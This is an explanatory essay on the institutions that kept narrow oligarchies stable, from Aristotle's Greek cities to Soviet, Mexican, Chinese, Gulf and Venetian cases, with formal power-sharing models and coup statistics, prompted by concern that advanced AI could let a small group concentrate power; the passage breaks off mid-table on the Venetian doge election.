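# Institutions that kept narrow oligarchies stable, and whether they could restrain a small group controlling advanced AI

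## What is a narrow oligarchy, and what does it mean for one to be stable?

An oligarchy is a government in which a few people rule. A narrow oligarchy is rule by a small group that chooses its own members and shares power among them. If voters outside the group choose its members, the government is representative, however few the seats. If one member decides everything and can remove the others at will, it is a personal dictatorship, even if a committee still meets. How small the group must be is less clear. The highest decision-making body of the Chinese Communist Party usually has seven to nine members. The Great Council of Venice, the assembly of nobles who filled the republic's offices, had more than two thousand at its height, though far fewer men ran the state from day to day.

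People who study advanced AI ask about narrow oligarchies because they worry that AI could put one in charge. In *Extreme power concentration*, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours places AI-enabled concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey. A post on the LessWrong forum, also called *Extreme power concentration*, argues that loyal AI agents could remove that need.

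### Two dangers

Aristotle argued in *Politics*, written around 350 BC, that oligarchies face more threats than democracies. An oligarchy faces a "double danger" because its members may fall out with the people or with one another. He thought a democracy was threatened only by conflict with its oligarchs, since the people seldom quarrel seriously among themselves.

Aristotle's examples suggest that quarrels among oligarchs and revolts by the people make each other worse. At Cnidos so few men had a share in the government that the notables quarrelled over it, and the people chose a leader from among the notables and overthrew the rest. When someone tries to make an oligarchy even narrower, the men who want equal rights have to call on the people for help. At Pharsalus, by contrast, a few men governed a large city, which Aristotle attributed to their good understanding with each other. These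 anecdotes are only a line or two long and were picked to illustrate an argument, so they are evidence of what can happen, not of how often it does. But the Greek oligarchs seem to have taken both dangers seriously. Simonton (2017) argues in *Classical Greek Oligarchy* that they designed institutions to share power among themselves and to direct repression at particular targets.

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik built a theory of modern dictatorship around the same two dangers. He calls the conflict with the population the problem of authoritarian control. A regime has to hold down a majority that has no share in power, and it does so by repressing people, buying them off, or both. He calls the conflict inside the regime the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. Hardly any dictator has enough soldiers, money and officials of his own to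 govern alone, so he governs with allies, such as generals, party bosses or old elite families. The people whose support he needs to stay in power are his ruling coalition. He would usually like more power at their expense, and he has chances to take it. Only the possibility that they will replace him deters him.

Protecting a regime against popular revolt can make it more vulnerable to a coup, and vice versa. A regime that relies on its army to put down protests gives the army the means to overthrow it. Aristotle gives the example of Corinth, where the oligarchs hired mercenaries because they could not trust the people to fight for them, and their general Timophanes made himself tyrant. Svolik's modern example is Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, who kept his army small and badly equipped to reduce this risk. That gave him some protection against his officers but left him with little against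 the mass protests of 2011.

### Why the members cannot simply agree to share

A group might not make a written power-sharing deal even if it would make everyone in the group safer. Svolik explains this by two conditions that he thinks hold in every dictatorship.

One is that no independent authority can enforce agreements among the people at the top. If one business partner breaks a contract, the other can go to a court that is independent of both and can compel either to comply. Each can therefore rely on the other's signature even if they dislike each other. This is called third-party enforcement, and a dictator and his generals have nothing like it. Their country may have a supreme court, but its judges owe their posts, and sometimes their lives, to the people they would have to rule against.

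The other condition is that violence is the final way to settle a dispute. Someone who loses an argument under the rules can still consider whether he would win a fight, and his colleagues know this. Most disputes never get that far, but the possibility affects what people are willing to concede and how far they can rely on a promise.

Oligarchs who lack an enforcer can create one, but an enforcer strong enough to compel the rulers may well be strong enough to replace them. Aristotle describes pairs of oligarchic factions that distrusted each other and handed the defence of the state to an army and a neutral arbiter, who often ended up as master of both factions. He says this happened at Larissa and Abydos.

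The remaining possibility is a self-enforcing rule, which members keep because they would lose more by breaking it. Political scientists have built formal models of when such rules hold. A written law alone is not enough, as Aristotle's story about the Greek colony of Thurii illustrates. A law there barred generals from re-election for five years. Some young officers who were popular with the troops wanted to abolish it and hold their commands permanently. The magistrates in charge resisted at first, then gave way because they thought no other changes would follow. More changes did follow, the magistrates could not stop them, and the officers' party ended up in control of the state.

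Svolik drew his two conditions from dictatorships since 1946, and they may be too absolute for some older oligarchies. Venice is the most likely exception, because its nobles used some of their councils to police others.

### Who removes dictators

Svolik also gathered data on all 316 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and then lost it by nonconstitutional means. He could establish what had happened to 303 of them.

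| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

So insiders removed more than two thirds of these leaders, over six times as many as popular uprisings did. This is the best single piece of evidence that colleagues are at least as serious a danger as popular uprisings. But insiders did not necessarily remove two thirds of all dictators, because the count leaves out every leader who died naturally, lost an election, lost a vote of a ruling body or handed over to an heir. Svolik's "insiders" also include anyone from the inner circle, the government or the repressive apparatus. The total therefore covers both the officers who overthrew Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana in 1966 and the Soviet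 leaders who replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, although only the Soviet case looks much like a quarrel within a narrow oligarchy.

The way autocrats lose power has also changed over time. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, extended Svolik's data to 2012 and found that coups ended the rule of about half of all autocrats who left office in the 1960s and 1970s, but of fewer than 10 percent in the latest decade. The share who fell to mass revolts rose from 4 to 12 percent after the Cold War. They counted only military seizures of power as coups and measured them against all exits, so their percentages do not match Svolik's, but the fall in coups is too large for these definitions to explain.

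Coups have since come back in Africa. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, report eleven there between 2020 and 2025. Some of those removed elected presidents, such as Alpha Condé of Guinea, so the eleven are only partly evidence of how dictators fall.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Figures like these are about leaders. Whether an oligarchy is stable is a different matter, and the word can mean three things:

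1. The group keeps power. The same party, family or class of nobles goes on ruling, whoever leads it.
2. The group stays plural. Several members go on sharing decisions, and nobody takes all the power for himself.
3. Offices change hands without violence. Leaders leave and successors arrive without killings, arrests or troops in the street.

These often don't go together. A ruling group can keep power even when its leader is removed violently. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, define a regime by the rules, written or not, that determine which group leaders come from and who influences policy. By that definition, only about 45 percent of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War brought a change of regime. In the rest, the ruling group lost a leader but kept power. In one of their examples, extremists assassinated President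 Anwar Sadat of Egypt, hoping to end the regime, but Hosni Mubarak, from Sadat's inner circle, took over.

The Chinese Communist Party is the most important example of a group that kept power but stopped sharing it among several leaders. It has ruled since 1949 and shows no sign of losing its hold. *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (Xinhua, 2026) reports on the October 2026 meeting of the Central Committee, the wider leadership body that meets about once a year. General Secretary Xi Jinping delivered the main address, presented the Politburo's report and explained the draft resolution himself, and the members unanimously approved the Politburo's work. The communique is the party's own account, so it is not enough to establish how much power Xi shares with his colleagues in private. But most specialists agree that the collective leadership of the years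 before 2012 is over, and it ended without any threat to the party's rule. Political scientists use the term personalisation for this process, in which one member takes over powers the group used to share.

A peaceful handover is weak evidence of plurality as well. Bashar al-Asad succeeded his father, Hafez, as president of Syria in 2000 without a fight, after Hafez had spent his last years eliminating anyone who might have challenged his son. The arrangements made at a handover can also collapse. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to a chosen successor in 2019 and kept the chairmanship of the Security Council. In January 2022, during mass protests, the successor forced him out of that post and arrested his former intelligence chief.

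Peace and plurality can conflict. A group stays plural partly because its members can remove the leader, and members who can do that sometimes will. Khrushchev's colleagues tried to remove him in 1957 and succeeded in 1964. Svolik classifies the removal as a coup, but it was bloodless, so it counts as a peaceful change of office. It also suggests that the Soviet leadership was still a group at the time. By contrast, nobody removed Stalin, who died in office after 26 years.

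A few decades without a coup may mean that a ruling group has learned to share power, or that one ruler has come to dominate it. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz 2022) extended the data on leaders' exits to 2019 and examined leaders who had lasted twenty years or more in the period since the Cold War. Coups, including removals by civilian elites, accounted for 10 percent of their exits. Death in office accounted for 31 percent, and for 40 percent among rulers who had concentrated power in their own hands. Svolik's explanation is that a leader who survives that long has often become too strong for his allies to threaten. Telling shared power from one-man rule therefore requires evidence about who actually made decisions.

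An oligarchy could be stable in all three senses and still treat its subjects terribly, because none of the three involves the welfare of anyone outside the group.

### Venice, China and the Gulf

The Republic of Venice is the only one of the three cases that lasted for centuries as a collective government. From 1268 its nobles chose the doge, the elected head of the republic, who normally served for life, through a long series of alternating lots and votes. Aristotle describes an earlier use of lots in the city of Heraea, which adopted them in place of elections because the electors kept choosing their own partisans. In 1297 the Venetian nobles began the Serrata, the closing of the Great Council to new families. The republic survived until 1797, when the Great Council voted to abolish itself as Napoleon's army threatened the city. Apart from some violent episodes, mostly in the fourteenth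 century, Venice did well on all three meanings of stability.

Collective leadership in China lasted about three decades on a generous count, from the early 1980s to 2012. After Mao Zedong died in 1976, Deng Xiaoping and his colleagues introduced fixed terms, term limits, a retirement age and regular meetings of party bodies (Shirk 2018, *China in Xi's "New Era"*). Power then passed peacefully to Jiang Zemin, to Hu Jintao and, in 2012, to Xi Jinping. Some scholars would date the start of collective leadership later. *China's leadership power increasingly concentrated*, from Stanford's security studies centre, CISAC, calls it a myth that Deng built an effective collective leadership, and Svolik also holds that formal institutions failed to constrain him. Cheng Li, in Brookings' *Chinese Politics in the Xi Jinping Era* (2016), placed the shift from strongman rule to collective leadership within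 the previous two decades. If only the Jiang and Hu years count, from 1989 to 2012, the system lasted 23 years and saw two handovers of the top post.

The ruling families of the Gulf are harder to date. The Al Sabah have ruled Kuwait since the eighteenth century, and the present Saudi kingdom dates from 1932. They are relevant because of the dynastic monarchy, which developed in the twentieth century. In this system the ruling family as a body holds the main offices of state, and its senior members have a say in who succeeds. Most of these families still rule, but in Saudi Arabia, King Salman, who took the throne in 2015, and his son Mohammed, crown prince since 2017, have taken over much of the power the princes used to share. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz left monarchies out of their 2022 analysis of dictators because succession works differently in them, and Svolik's count omits hereditary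 successions, so the evidence on the Gulf has to come mainly from histories of particular families.

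## When can rules bind the leader of a ruling group?

No court stands above a ruling group, so the leader's colleagues have to enforce its rules themselves, usually by threatening to replace him. Boix and Svolik (2013) argue in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government* that parties, legislatures and advisory councils help a dictator and his allies share power only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel.

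### The Boix and Svolik model

The model starts with a leader who cannot rule alone. Suppose he controls 10 percent of the power in a country and needs a coalition with 60 percent to keep everyone else out. He recruits allies who together hold the other 50 percent, and promises them a share of the benefits of governing, such as money, appointments or policies they want. Boix and Svolik have in mind regional notables who each have little national influence on their own.

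Once the allies have given their support, the leader gains in the short run by keeping their share. He can refuse to pay them or claim there is nothing to pay them with. The lie is hard to catch because dictatorships are secretive. In the model, the government has plenty to distribute in a good year and nothing in a bad year, and only the leader knows which kind of year it is. An ally who receives nothing cannot tell whether the leader had a bad year or is cheating him.

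The allies can punish the leader only by rebelling, which here means joining a challenger, so plots and coups count. Rebellion is a crude punishment, with no milder version for a smaller offence, and it works only if enough allies act at once. If it fails, the leader punishes those who joined. If it succeeds, those who stayed loyal lose everything. Each ally has a private and slightly inaccurate idea of what the challenger is offering, and does not know what the others have heard. Boix and Svolik show that he will then rebel only if the offer looks better than this threshold:

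threshold = fraction of allies needed × (what the leader pays + the penalty for a failed rebellion)

A leader can therefore protect himself by paying his allies more or by punishing rebels more harshly, and can substitute one for the other.

The fraction of allies who must defect to remove a leader depends on how much power the leader holds himself. In the example, people outside the coalition hold 40 percent of the power. A challenger who wins over all of them still needs 20 percentage points from the leader's allies to reach 60 percent. If the leader holds 10 percent, his allies hold 50 percent, and two fifths of them have to defect. If he holds 30 percent, they hold only 30 percent, and two thirds have to defect. As his share approaches 40 percent, nearly all of them have to defect. So a leader who builds up his own power becomes much harder to remove, even if his allies like him no better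 than before.

Without a council, the allies have to threaten rebellion every time they go unpaid, because otherwise the leader could claim a bad year whenever he liked. The threat may stop him stealing, but it also puts an honest leader at risk of being overthrown in every bad year. If the allies meet regularly to review revenue, spending and major decisions, they can see whether the year really is bad and save rebellion for real breaches. The leader no longer risks being overthrown for bad luck, so he can expect to stay in power longer and has more to lose by cheating. A dictator might therefore willingly set up a council that limits him.

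The condition for sharing can be written exactly. Let *a* be the share of the benefits owed to the allies, π the probability of a good year, and φ the probability that a rebellion succeeds when the leader has paid the allies nothing. Let δ be the weight the leader puts on next year compared with this year, somewhere between 0 and 1. He keeps the agreement when:

- without a council, δ ≥ *a* / (*a* + φ(π − *a*))
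- with a council, δ ≥ *a* / (*a* + φπ(1 − *a*))

Suppose the leader owes the allies 40 percent, four years in five are good, and a rebellion would succeed half the time. Then δ, the leader's patience, has to be at least 0.67 without a council and 0.63 with one, so a council makes sharing possible with a slightly less patient leader. But if φ, the chance that a rebellion succeeds, falls to zero, both thresholds rise to 1, and no leader who cares even a little less about next year than about this one will share anything.

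The gain in this example is small, even though Boix and Svolik generously assume that councils reveal the government's accounts completely. A real council whose chairman controls the paperwork would reveal less.

### A power grab in numbers

A simpler example shows how detection and rebellion work together. It is an illustration and not part of the Boix and Svolik model.

Suppose a leader's agreed share of power is worth 40 to him, and taking over some of his colleagues' powers would raise it to 60. His colleagues detect the grab with probability *m*. If they detect it, they rebel, and with probability *p* they succeed and he gets nothing. Otherwise he keeps the 60. On average the grab leaves him with 60(1 − *mp*), which is more than his agreed 40 when *mp* is below one third.

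| Chance that colleagues detect the grab | Value if a rebellion succeeds 50% of the time | Value if a rebellion succeeds 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 48 | 52.8 |
| 80% | 36 | 45.6 |
| 100% | 30 | 42 |

When rebellions succeed half the time, a council that raises the chance of detecting a power grab from 40 to 80 percent turns the grab from a gain for the leader into a loss. When they succeed only 30 percent of the time, the grab is worth more than 40 to him even if detection is certain, so his colleagues could not deter him.

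A leader who wants to escape a council's control can therefore lower *p* instead of abolishing the council, for example by giving his own men command of the troops around the capital. How much this achieves depends on whether the troops obey, a limit on rulers that Dragu and Polborn (2013) emphasise.

The example treats the power grab as a single event. If a leader can take power in steps, each successful step may lower *p* for the next, and the early steps may be too small or ambiguous to be worth a rebellion. *Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) describes an earlier model by Svolik in which such steps can end in personal autocracy. The leader's allies see his actions only imperfectly, and he uses their uncertainty to take power at their expense.

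### The Soviet Politburo and the Mexican ruling party

Boix and Svolik tested their argument on two historical cases before turning to statistics. One was the Politburo, the main decision-making body of the Soviet Communist Party. From 1919 until the purges of 1936 to 1938, its members discussed and decided the main questions and generally followed formal rules on membership, agenda and procedure. By the time of the purges, Stalin had enough power to rule alone. The formal rules stayed almost the same, but he now made the key decisions with four to eight men he picked himself. He set the time, place and agenda of their meetings, which often took place late at night and left no record.

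The rules barely changed, so they cannot explain why the Politburo restrained its leader in one period and not in the other. Boix and Svolik think the distribution of power explains the difference, and they cite two later episodes. During the Second World War, Stalin's associates had to run large parts of the state and regained some independence, and after the war he attacked them one by one to restore his position. Between 1950 and 1952, his health declined and he was often away from Moscow. The others kept meeting without him 38 to 42 times a year, as the Bureau of the Presidium of the Council of Ministers. They adopted fixed membership rules, portfolios and agendas, which became a basis for the collective leadership after his death.

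This is good evidence for the central condition because it compares the same party, and many of the same men, under different balances of power. It is weaker evidence that meetings themselves restrain anyone. When Stalin was absent, the members had more power, but they also had more need to meet, because nobody was there to give them orders.

Mexico comes closer to showing the effect of an institution. It had more than fifty presidents in its first four decades after independence in 1821, followed by a long dictatorship and a civil war among revolutionary generals. After Álvaro Obregón, the dominant general of the 1920s, was assassinated, no remaining strongman could easily seize power. Plutarco Elías Calles, who was then in charge, barred the top generals from running for president and in 1929 united the main factions in a single party, later called the Institutional Revolutionary Party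 (PRI). About a quarter of the army rebelled, but the government easily crushed the revolt, which was the last of its kind. Presidents then left office on schedule every six years for most of the century.

The timing fits the claim that institutions work when power is fairly even, but it also makes it hard to say how much the party contributed. The strongest generals were dead and the rebels of 1929 had lost, so Mexican politics might have become calmer even with a weaker party, though it probably would not have stayed calm for seventy years.

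### Which leaders a council can help

Myerson (2008) argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* that a leader can credibly recruit only limited support if no third party can judge his conduct, because supporters expect him to forget what he owes them. In Myerson's account, a council helps because all the supporters find out if the leader cheats one of them, and they can abandon him together.

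Gehlbach and colleagues present a small version of their model with one leader and two notables. The numbers here are illustrative and fit its conditions. Supporting the leader costs each notable 3 in each of two periods. If the leader survives to the end, each notable gains 4 and the leader gains 5. Each notable therefore needs a payment of 2 after the first period to make his support worthwhile. The leader is certain to survive if both notables support him and certain to fall if neither does.

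In a simple example, a leader has promised two notables 2 each for their support, and holding power is worth 5 to him. He is sure to survive with both of them and has a 70 percent chance with only one. If he pays both, he ends up with 1. If he cheats one and the other does not know, the other keeps supporting him, and the leader ends up with 1.5 on average (0.7 × 5, minus the one payment of 2). He therefore cheats, and because the notables can foresee this, they will not support him. If each can see whether the other has been paid, both desert him when he cheats either, so he does better by paying both.

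Councils solve this problem only for leaders of intermediate power. A weaker leader, who would survive only half the time with one supporter, gets just 0.5 from cheating, so he pays both notables even without a council. If a leader would survive 80 percent of the time with one supporter, a council does not help, because each notable gains by supporting him whatever the other does, and they can no longer threaten to desert him together.

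Boix and Svolik reach a similar conclusion to Myerson's but disagree about the mechanism. They doubt that shared expectations decide whether people rebel when the stakes are so high, and think that hard facts, such as who controls what, matter more. If Myerson is right, regular meetings can create a threat by allowing people to act together who could not before, whereas if Boix and Svolik are right, meetings can only help members make better use of a threat they already have. The historical evidence does not settle this, because a body like the Politburo both informs its members and brings them together.

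A group can also hold together with no institutions. Gehlbach and colleagues summarise a 2008 model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, in which any set of members with more combined power than the rest can eliminate them and divide their share. Two members of unequal strength cannot coexist, because the stronger eliminates the weaker. Three members with power 3, 4 and 5 can coexist, because although any two could eliminate the third, the weaker of the two refuses, knowing he would be next. If a fourth member with power 10 joins, the other three eliminate him, because together they have 12 and they are safe with one another afterwards. Acemoglu and colleagues compare him to Lavrentiy Beria, the Soviet security chief whom the other leaders eliminated after Stalin's death.

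A weak member is protected here because his colleagues need him against each other. That protection is fragile. If the strongest of the three grows in power from 5 to 8, he outweighs the other two combined and can eliminate both.

A leader could try to make his promises believable by giving his allies military power. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) include the post of defence minister among the arrangements by which autocrats share power. But an ally who controls troops can use them to take the leader's share of power as well as to defend his own. Paine calls this a threat-enhancing effect, and in his model sharing power does not always solve the problem of unreliable promises. The leader may prefer to risk leaving his allies discontented but without troops.

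### Promises of future office

Much of what a leader offers his allies is a promise of future reward, such as a ministry in three years or a chance to succeed him. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, uses a simple game to show why these promises are hard to believe. A potential rival can build a secret organisation against the dictator or work within the existing system. If he works within the system, he has no independent power, so the dictator does best by giving him nothing. If he builds the organisation and becomes strong enough to win, he does best by rebelling, even if the dictator offers him a payment first. Every ally therefore has a reason to become strong, which puts the dictator in constant danger.

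Magaloni's solution is for the dictator to give up control of appointments. If a party decides who gets legislative seats, governorships and cabinet posts, and everyone expects it to last, a loyal member can count on a career whether or not the dictator likes him. Each office leads to a better one, so the member has more to lose by conspiring as he rises. The dictator can still purge members, but each purge makes the rest less sure of their careers and more willing to conspire, so he has a reason to limit purges.

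The most senior members want the top job, and they will wait for it only if it comes up regularly. Calles could bring the other Mexican warlords into a party because he ruled out re-election, including his own. A general who might be president in six or twelve years had less reason to kill the current one. Magaloni thinks something similar helps monarchies, where members of the royal family expect to benefit in the long run from keeping the system intact. Regular succession requires some deception, since several powerful men must each believe they have a reasonable chance of being next.

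Magaloni also has an unusual explanation for why some ruling parties allow opposition parties to compete. A dissatisfied minister has to risk a coup or a rebellion to challenge the leader where only one party is legal. If other parties are allowed, he can leave and run against the leader instead, which is easier and safer. The leader then has to treat his senior colleagues better to keep them. By this reasoning, even elections that the ruling party always wins can restrain the leader, provided he cannot cancel them.

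The theory explains why a strong party is useful, but Magaloni admits that it does not address how parties become credible in the first place. She suggests that some, such as those of Stalin and Mao, first went through heavy purging. The gap is serious because a dictator who can give a party control over appointments may be able to take it back. The deterrent is again the risk that the party's members will turn on him.

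### Do more members mean more checks?

On average, a leader surrounded by many powerful colleagues seems to be more constrained than one surrounded by few. But each additional colleague also gives the others a reason to wait, because all of them benefit if somebody stops a power grab, while whoever confronts the leader risks prison or worse. For example, a general who is the only person capable of resisting has to do it himself, but if the regime has a strong party, he can hope the party will.

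The volunteer's dilemma, a standard model of this situation, shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose any one member could stop the leader by objecting, and that objecting harms him half as much as stopping the leader would benefit him. If the members cannot coordinate and all reason alike, the chance that at least one objects is 75 percent with two members, 55 percent with seven and 51 percent with twenty-five. Adding members makes resistance less likely, but most of the drop comes with the first seven.

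Researchers tested the free-riding argument in 2026 on 2,515 yearly observations of autocracies since 1946. They looked at attempted coups by insiders who wanted to replace the leader but keep the regime, and separated those led by the military from those led by party officials. Each group attempted fewer coups when the other was stronger. The predicted probability of at least one military coup attempt fell from more than half with a weak party to nearly zero with a strong one. Coups are harder for mechanised armies, which rely heavily on armoured vehicles, so if party officials were waiting for the army to act, they should have waited less in countries with such armies. A one-standard-deviation increase in mechanisation went with a 12 percent increase in the likelihood of a party-led coup.

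These results are consistent with free riding, but two other explanations fit the main pattern at least as well. Officers may distrust the party and hold back for fear that it would side with the leader, rather than in the hope that somebody else will act. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, similarly argues that regime members who lack cohesion can lose their influence over a dictator even when he shares power widely. Alternatively, a strong party may be able to restrain the leader without a coup, so fewer occur. The statistical model is meant to allow for regimes in which nobody wants a coup, but it cannot measure what people want. The mechanisation result is harder to explain by either distrust or party restraint, though it is an increase in a rare event.

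The study also compares the strength of two organisations, so it does not directly test whether a council of twenty-five restrains its chairman less than a council of seven. But it is evidence against the view that adding another powerful body always constrains a leader more.

Selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues published in 2003, suggests that the size of the ruling coalition matters less than how easily the leader can replace its members. The coalition consists of the people whose support the leader currently needs, and their replacements would come from a larger pool. A challenger may promise coalition members more money to defect, but once in power he might replace them with others from the pool. The larger the pool, the bigger this risk, and the less the leader has to pay for loyalty.

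In Gehlbach and colleagues' simplified version, a leader with revenue of 100 and ten supporters drawn from a pool of 100 people needs to pay each supporter only 1, and keeps 90. If the pool contains only 20 people, he has to pay each of the ten supporters 5, and keeps 50. A closed group whose members are hard to replace is therefore in a stronger position against its leader than an open group of the same size, at least as long as the leader cannot admit new people to the pool.

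### What the statistics can show

Many researchers have tried to measure whether institutions make dictatorships more stable. According to *Accessing the State*, a central finding of this research is that institutionalised dictatorships, especially those with established ruling parties, tend to be the most stable.

Boix and Svolik used legislatures as their measure of power-sharing institutions. A draft of their article reported that leaders of dictatorships with a legislature lasted 8.5 years on average, compared with 6.1 years for those without one. Leaders without a legislature were about three times as likely to lose power through a coup or revolt. With controls for factors such as income and regime type, a legislature reduced the risk of a coup about eightfold.

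They also tested whether legislatures appear where power is more evenly distributed. Because that distribution can't be measured directly, they used the concentration of a country's exports, on the theory that a dictator needs fewer allies if he can rely on income from a single product. In a highly diversified economy, a dictator without a legislature had about a 1 in 8 chance of creating one in a given year. In a single-product economy, the chance was about 1 in 28, or 3.6 percent. The end of the Cold War, when many dictators lost foreign support, raised that to 6.9 percent. Oil exports, however, had no statistically significant effect, which is a problem for the theory because oil is the most obvious case of wealth that a ruler can control without many allies.

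Magaloni compared types of regime between 1950 and 2000, a sample of about 4,400 country-years of dictatorship. Half of military regimes had ended within five years, and fewer than 10 percent lasted beyond ten. The corresponding ten-year figure was 95 percent for regimes with a single legal party and close to 75 percent for those where a dominant party allowed others to compete. Her year-by-year figures show smaller differences:

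| Type of regime | Share still of the same type a year later |
|---|---|
| Monarchy | 97.1% |
| Single party | 95.0% |
| Dominant party with opposition parties | 93.4% |
| Military | 89.6% |

If these rates applied every year, about a third of military regimes would remain after a decade, and about 60 percent of single-party regimes rather than 95 percent. Single-party regimes last longer than military ones by either count, but the size of their advantage depends heavily on what counts as the end of a regime. Monarchies also do well, which fits Magaloni's point about families with a long-term stake in the system. But a monarchy can survive under a king who shares nothing with his relatives.

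Later work has narrowed the claim about coups. In *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won’t prevent your overthrow*, Sudduth reports on research with Nam Kyu Kim covering 1946 to 2010. They found that parties and legislatures reduced the number of coups that replaced only the leader, but had a negligible effect on coups that threw out the whole ruling group, which made up more than 62 percent of the total. Sudduth's explanation is that members of the ruling group can use a party or legislature to deal with a bad leader peacefully, while officers who want to destroy the regime usually have no seat in either and nothing to gain from keeping them.

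The coups that matter most for a narrow oligarchy are those that replace only the leader, so this result partly supports Boix and Svolik. But here too, a lack of coups may only mean that the leader has become too strong for his colleagues to attempt one.

The existence of a legislature is also evidently a poor guide to whether it restrains anyone. In Sudduth's data, about 78 percent of the yearly observations had a legislature and 73 percent had a ruling party, including many from countries where one man decided everything. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Legislative Power-Sharing and Autocratic Survival*, Bryce Hecht writes that empirical support for the stabilising effect of legislatures remains limited. Hecht (2025), in *The Legislative Power-Sharing in Non-Democracies Dataset*, therefore estimates how much influence legislatures had in 6,814 country-years between 1946 and 2023.

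Better measurement would not solve the hardest problem, which is that rulers do not adopt institutions at random. A group whose members are strong and fairly equal is more likely to insist on a council and more likely to deter a power grab, with or without the council. Councils will then go with fewer successful power grabs in the data even if they do nothing to prevent them. This objection is especially serious for Boix and Svolik, because their theory implies that an even balance of power both sustains institutions and makes the threat of rebellion credible. Controlling for income or population does not remove the problem, and export concentration is only a rough proxy for the balance of power.

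The ideal test would compare groups with the same balance of power, some of which adopted a rule for reasons unrelated to that balance. History rarely provides such a comparison. The next best evidence comes from following a single group to see whether its members enforced a rule when the leader wanted to break it, and what happened when their power changed. Even specialists can misjudge from the outside whether a rule binds a leader. In 2012, the year Xi Jinping took over the Chinese Communist Party, Svolik still treated China as a country where changes of leader had become regular and institutionalised.

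## How did Venice elect its doge, and what did the lottery achieve?

Because the doge normally served for life, a faction that captured the office could keep it for decades. To guard against this, the Venetian nobles adopted a ten-round procedure in 1268 that alternated lots and votes, and they used it until the republic fell. The lots (sortition) decided who took part. The votes required supermajorities, so a bare majority could not decide everything.

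### The ten rounds

| Round | What happened | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lots reduced the Great Council to 30 men | none |
| 2 | Lots reduced the 30 to 9 | none |
| 3 | The 9 elected 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lots reduced the 40 to 12 | none |
| 5 | The 12 elected 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lots reduced the 25 to 9 | none |
| 7 | The 9 elected 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lots reduced the 45 to 11 | none |
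| 9 | The 11 elected 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | The 41 elected the doge | 25 of 41 |

In a voting round, the members proposed names and approved or rejected each one, with no limit on how many they could approve. If too few names reached the threshold, they voted again.

Fordham's *The Chronicles of Venice* reprints an account of the first election under these rules, which made Lorenzo Tiepolo doge. Every member of the Great Council took a ball of wax, and thirty of the balls contained a slip of parchment marked "Lector". Officials broke the balls open in front of everyone. The thirty men with marked balls then drew again, this time with nine marked balls. The nine who drew those named forty others. A boy of eleven then drew a ball from a hat for each of the forty, and anyone whose ball was empty had to leave.

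The economist Molinari (2019), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, adds that no committee could include two members of the same family and that a nominee's relatives could not vote. It is not certain that both rules applied from the start. Da Mosto (1937), in *Doge*, a guide to the Venetian state archive, dates the ban on candidates' relatives and on two members of one family among the final 41 to 1473. He also dates the minimum age of thirty, the threshold of 25 votes and the use of a boy to 1328, but all three appear in the account of 1268, so the 1328 law may have confirmed an existing practice. The same account gives the threshold in the fifth round as eight of twelve, while modern descriptions give nine.

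The Venetians also tried to isolate the electors by shutting them in a wing of the doge's palace, boarding up the windows and letting nobody communicate with them until there was a doge. Campaigning was a crime. The first nine rounds took three days on average, according to Molinari, and the last could take anything from a few hours to the thirty days needed in 1618.

### How the procedure developed

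The Venetians developed this system over about a century. In 1172, after the assassination of Doge Vitale II Michiel, they transferred the election from the popular assembly to eleven men appointed by the Great Council. In 1178 they replaced the eleven with a two-stage procedure. The council named four men, who chose forty electors, each approved by at least three of the four. The forty then elected the doge by simple majority.

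In 1229 the forty electors split evenly, and lots settled the tie in favour of Jacopo Tiepolo, Lorenzo's father. The Venetians then added a forty-first elector to prevent another tie. In 1268 they introduced the repeated lots.

Ordinary Venetians at first kept a formal right to approve the result, but gradually lost it. Until 1423, according to Da Mosto, officials presented each new doge to the people with the words "This is your Doge, if you like him". After that, they only announced whom they had elected.

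In *Electing the Doge of Venice*, the computer scientists Mowbray and Gollmann (2007) found that every voting round before the last required approval from three quarters of the committee, rounded up. The rule of 1178, which required three approvals out of four, fits the same formula.

This made it very hard for small factions to unite against the largest one. They could collect seven votes in a committee of nine without its support only if the largest faction had at most two members. Each of the others would then have only one, so seven factions would have to agree. In the committee of twelve, at least five would have to agree.

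### What a minority could expect

A faction with just over half the votes wins every time under simple majority rule, and everyone else always loses. Mowbray and Gollmann calculated how far the Venetian procedure changed this. They assumed that:

- the nobles form two factions, each with one candidate, and nobody changes sides;
- a faction with enough votes to reach the threshold fills the next committee with its own men, as far as it has them;
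- if neither faction has enough, they divide the next committee in proportion to their current seats;
- the last 41 electors decide by simple majority.

The last assumption departs from the real threshold of 25. They also ignored the rule of one member per family, because they had no figures for family sizes. They assumed there were few candidates because a small number of families dominated the office, and many nobles may not have wanted it because it was expensive and tightly restricted.

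Under these assumptions, the outcome depends almost entirely on the first committee of nine. A faction with seven of its seats can fill all forty places in the next round with its own members, if it has enough of them. It then controls every later committee, so the election is effectively decided by the third round.

Take a faction with one third of a large electorate. Its chances follow from the coefficients that Mowbray and Gollmann published for each possible division of the nine seats:

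| Faction's seats among the first nine | Probability | Chance of then electing the doge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 37.7% | 0% |
| 3 | 27.3% | 20% |
| 4 | 20.5% | 39% |
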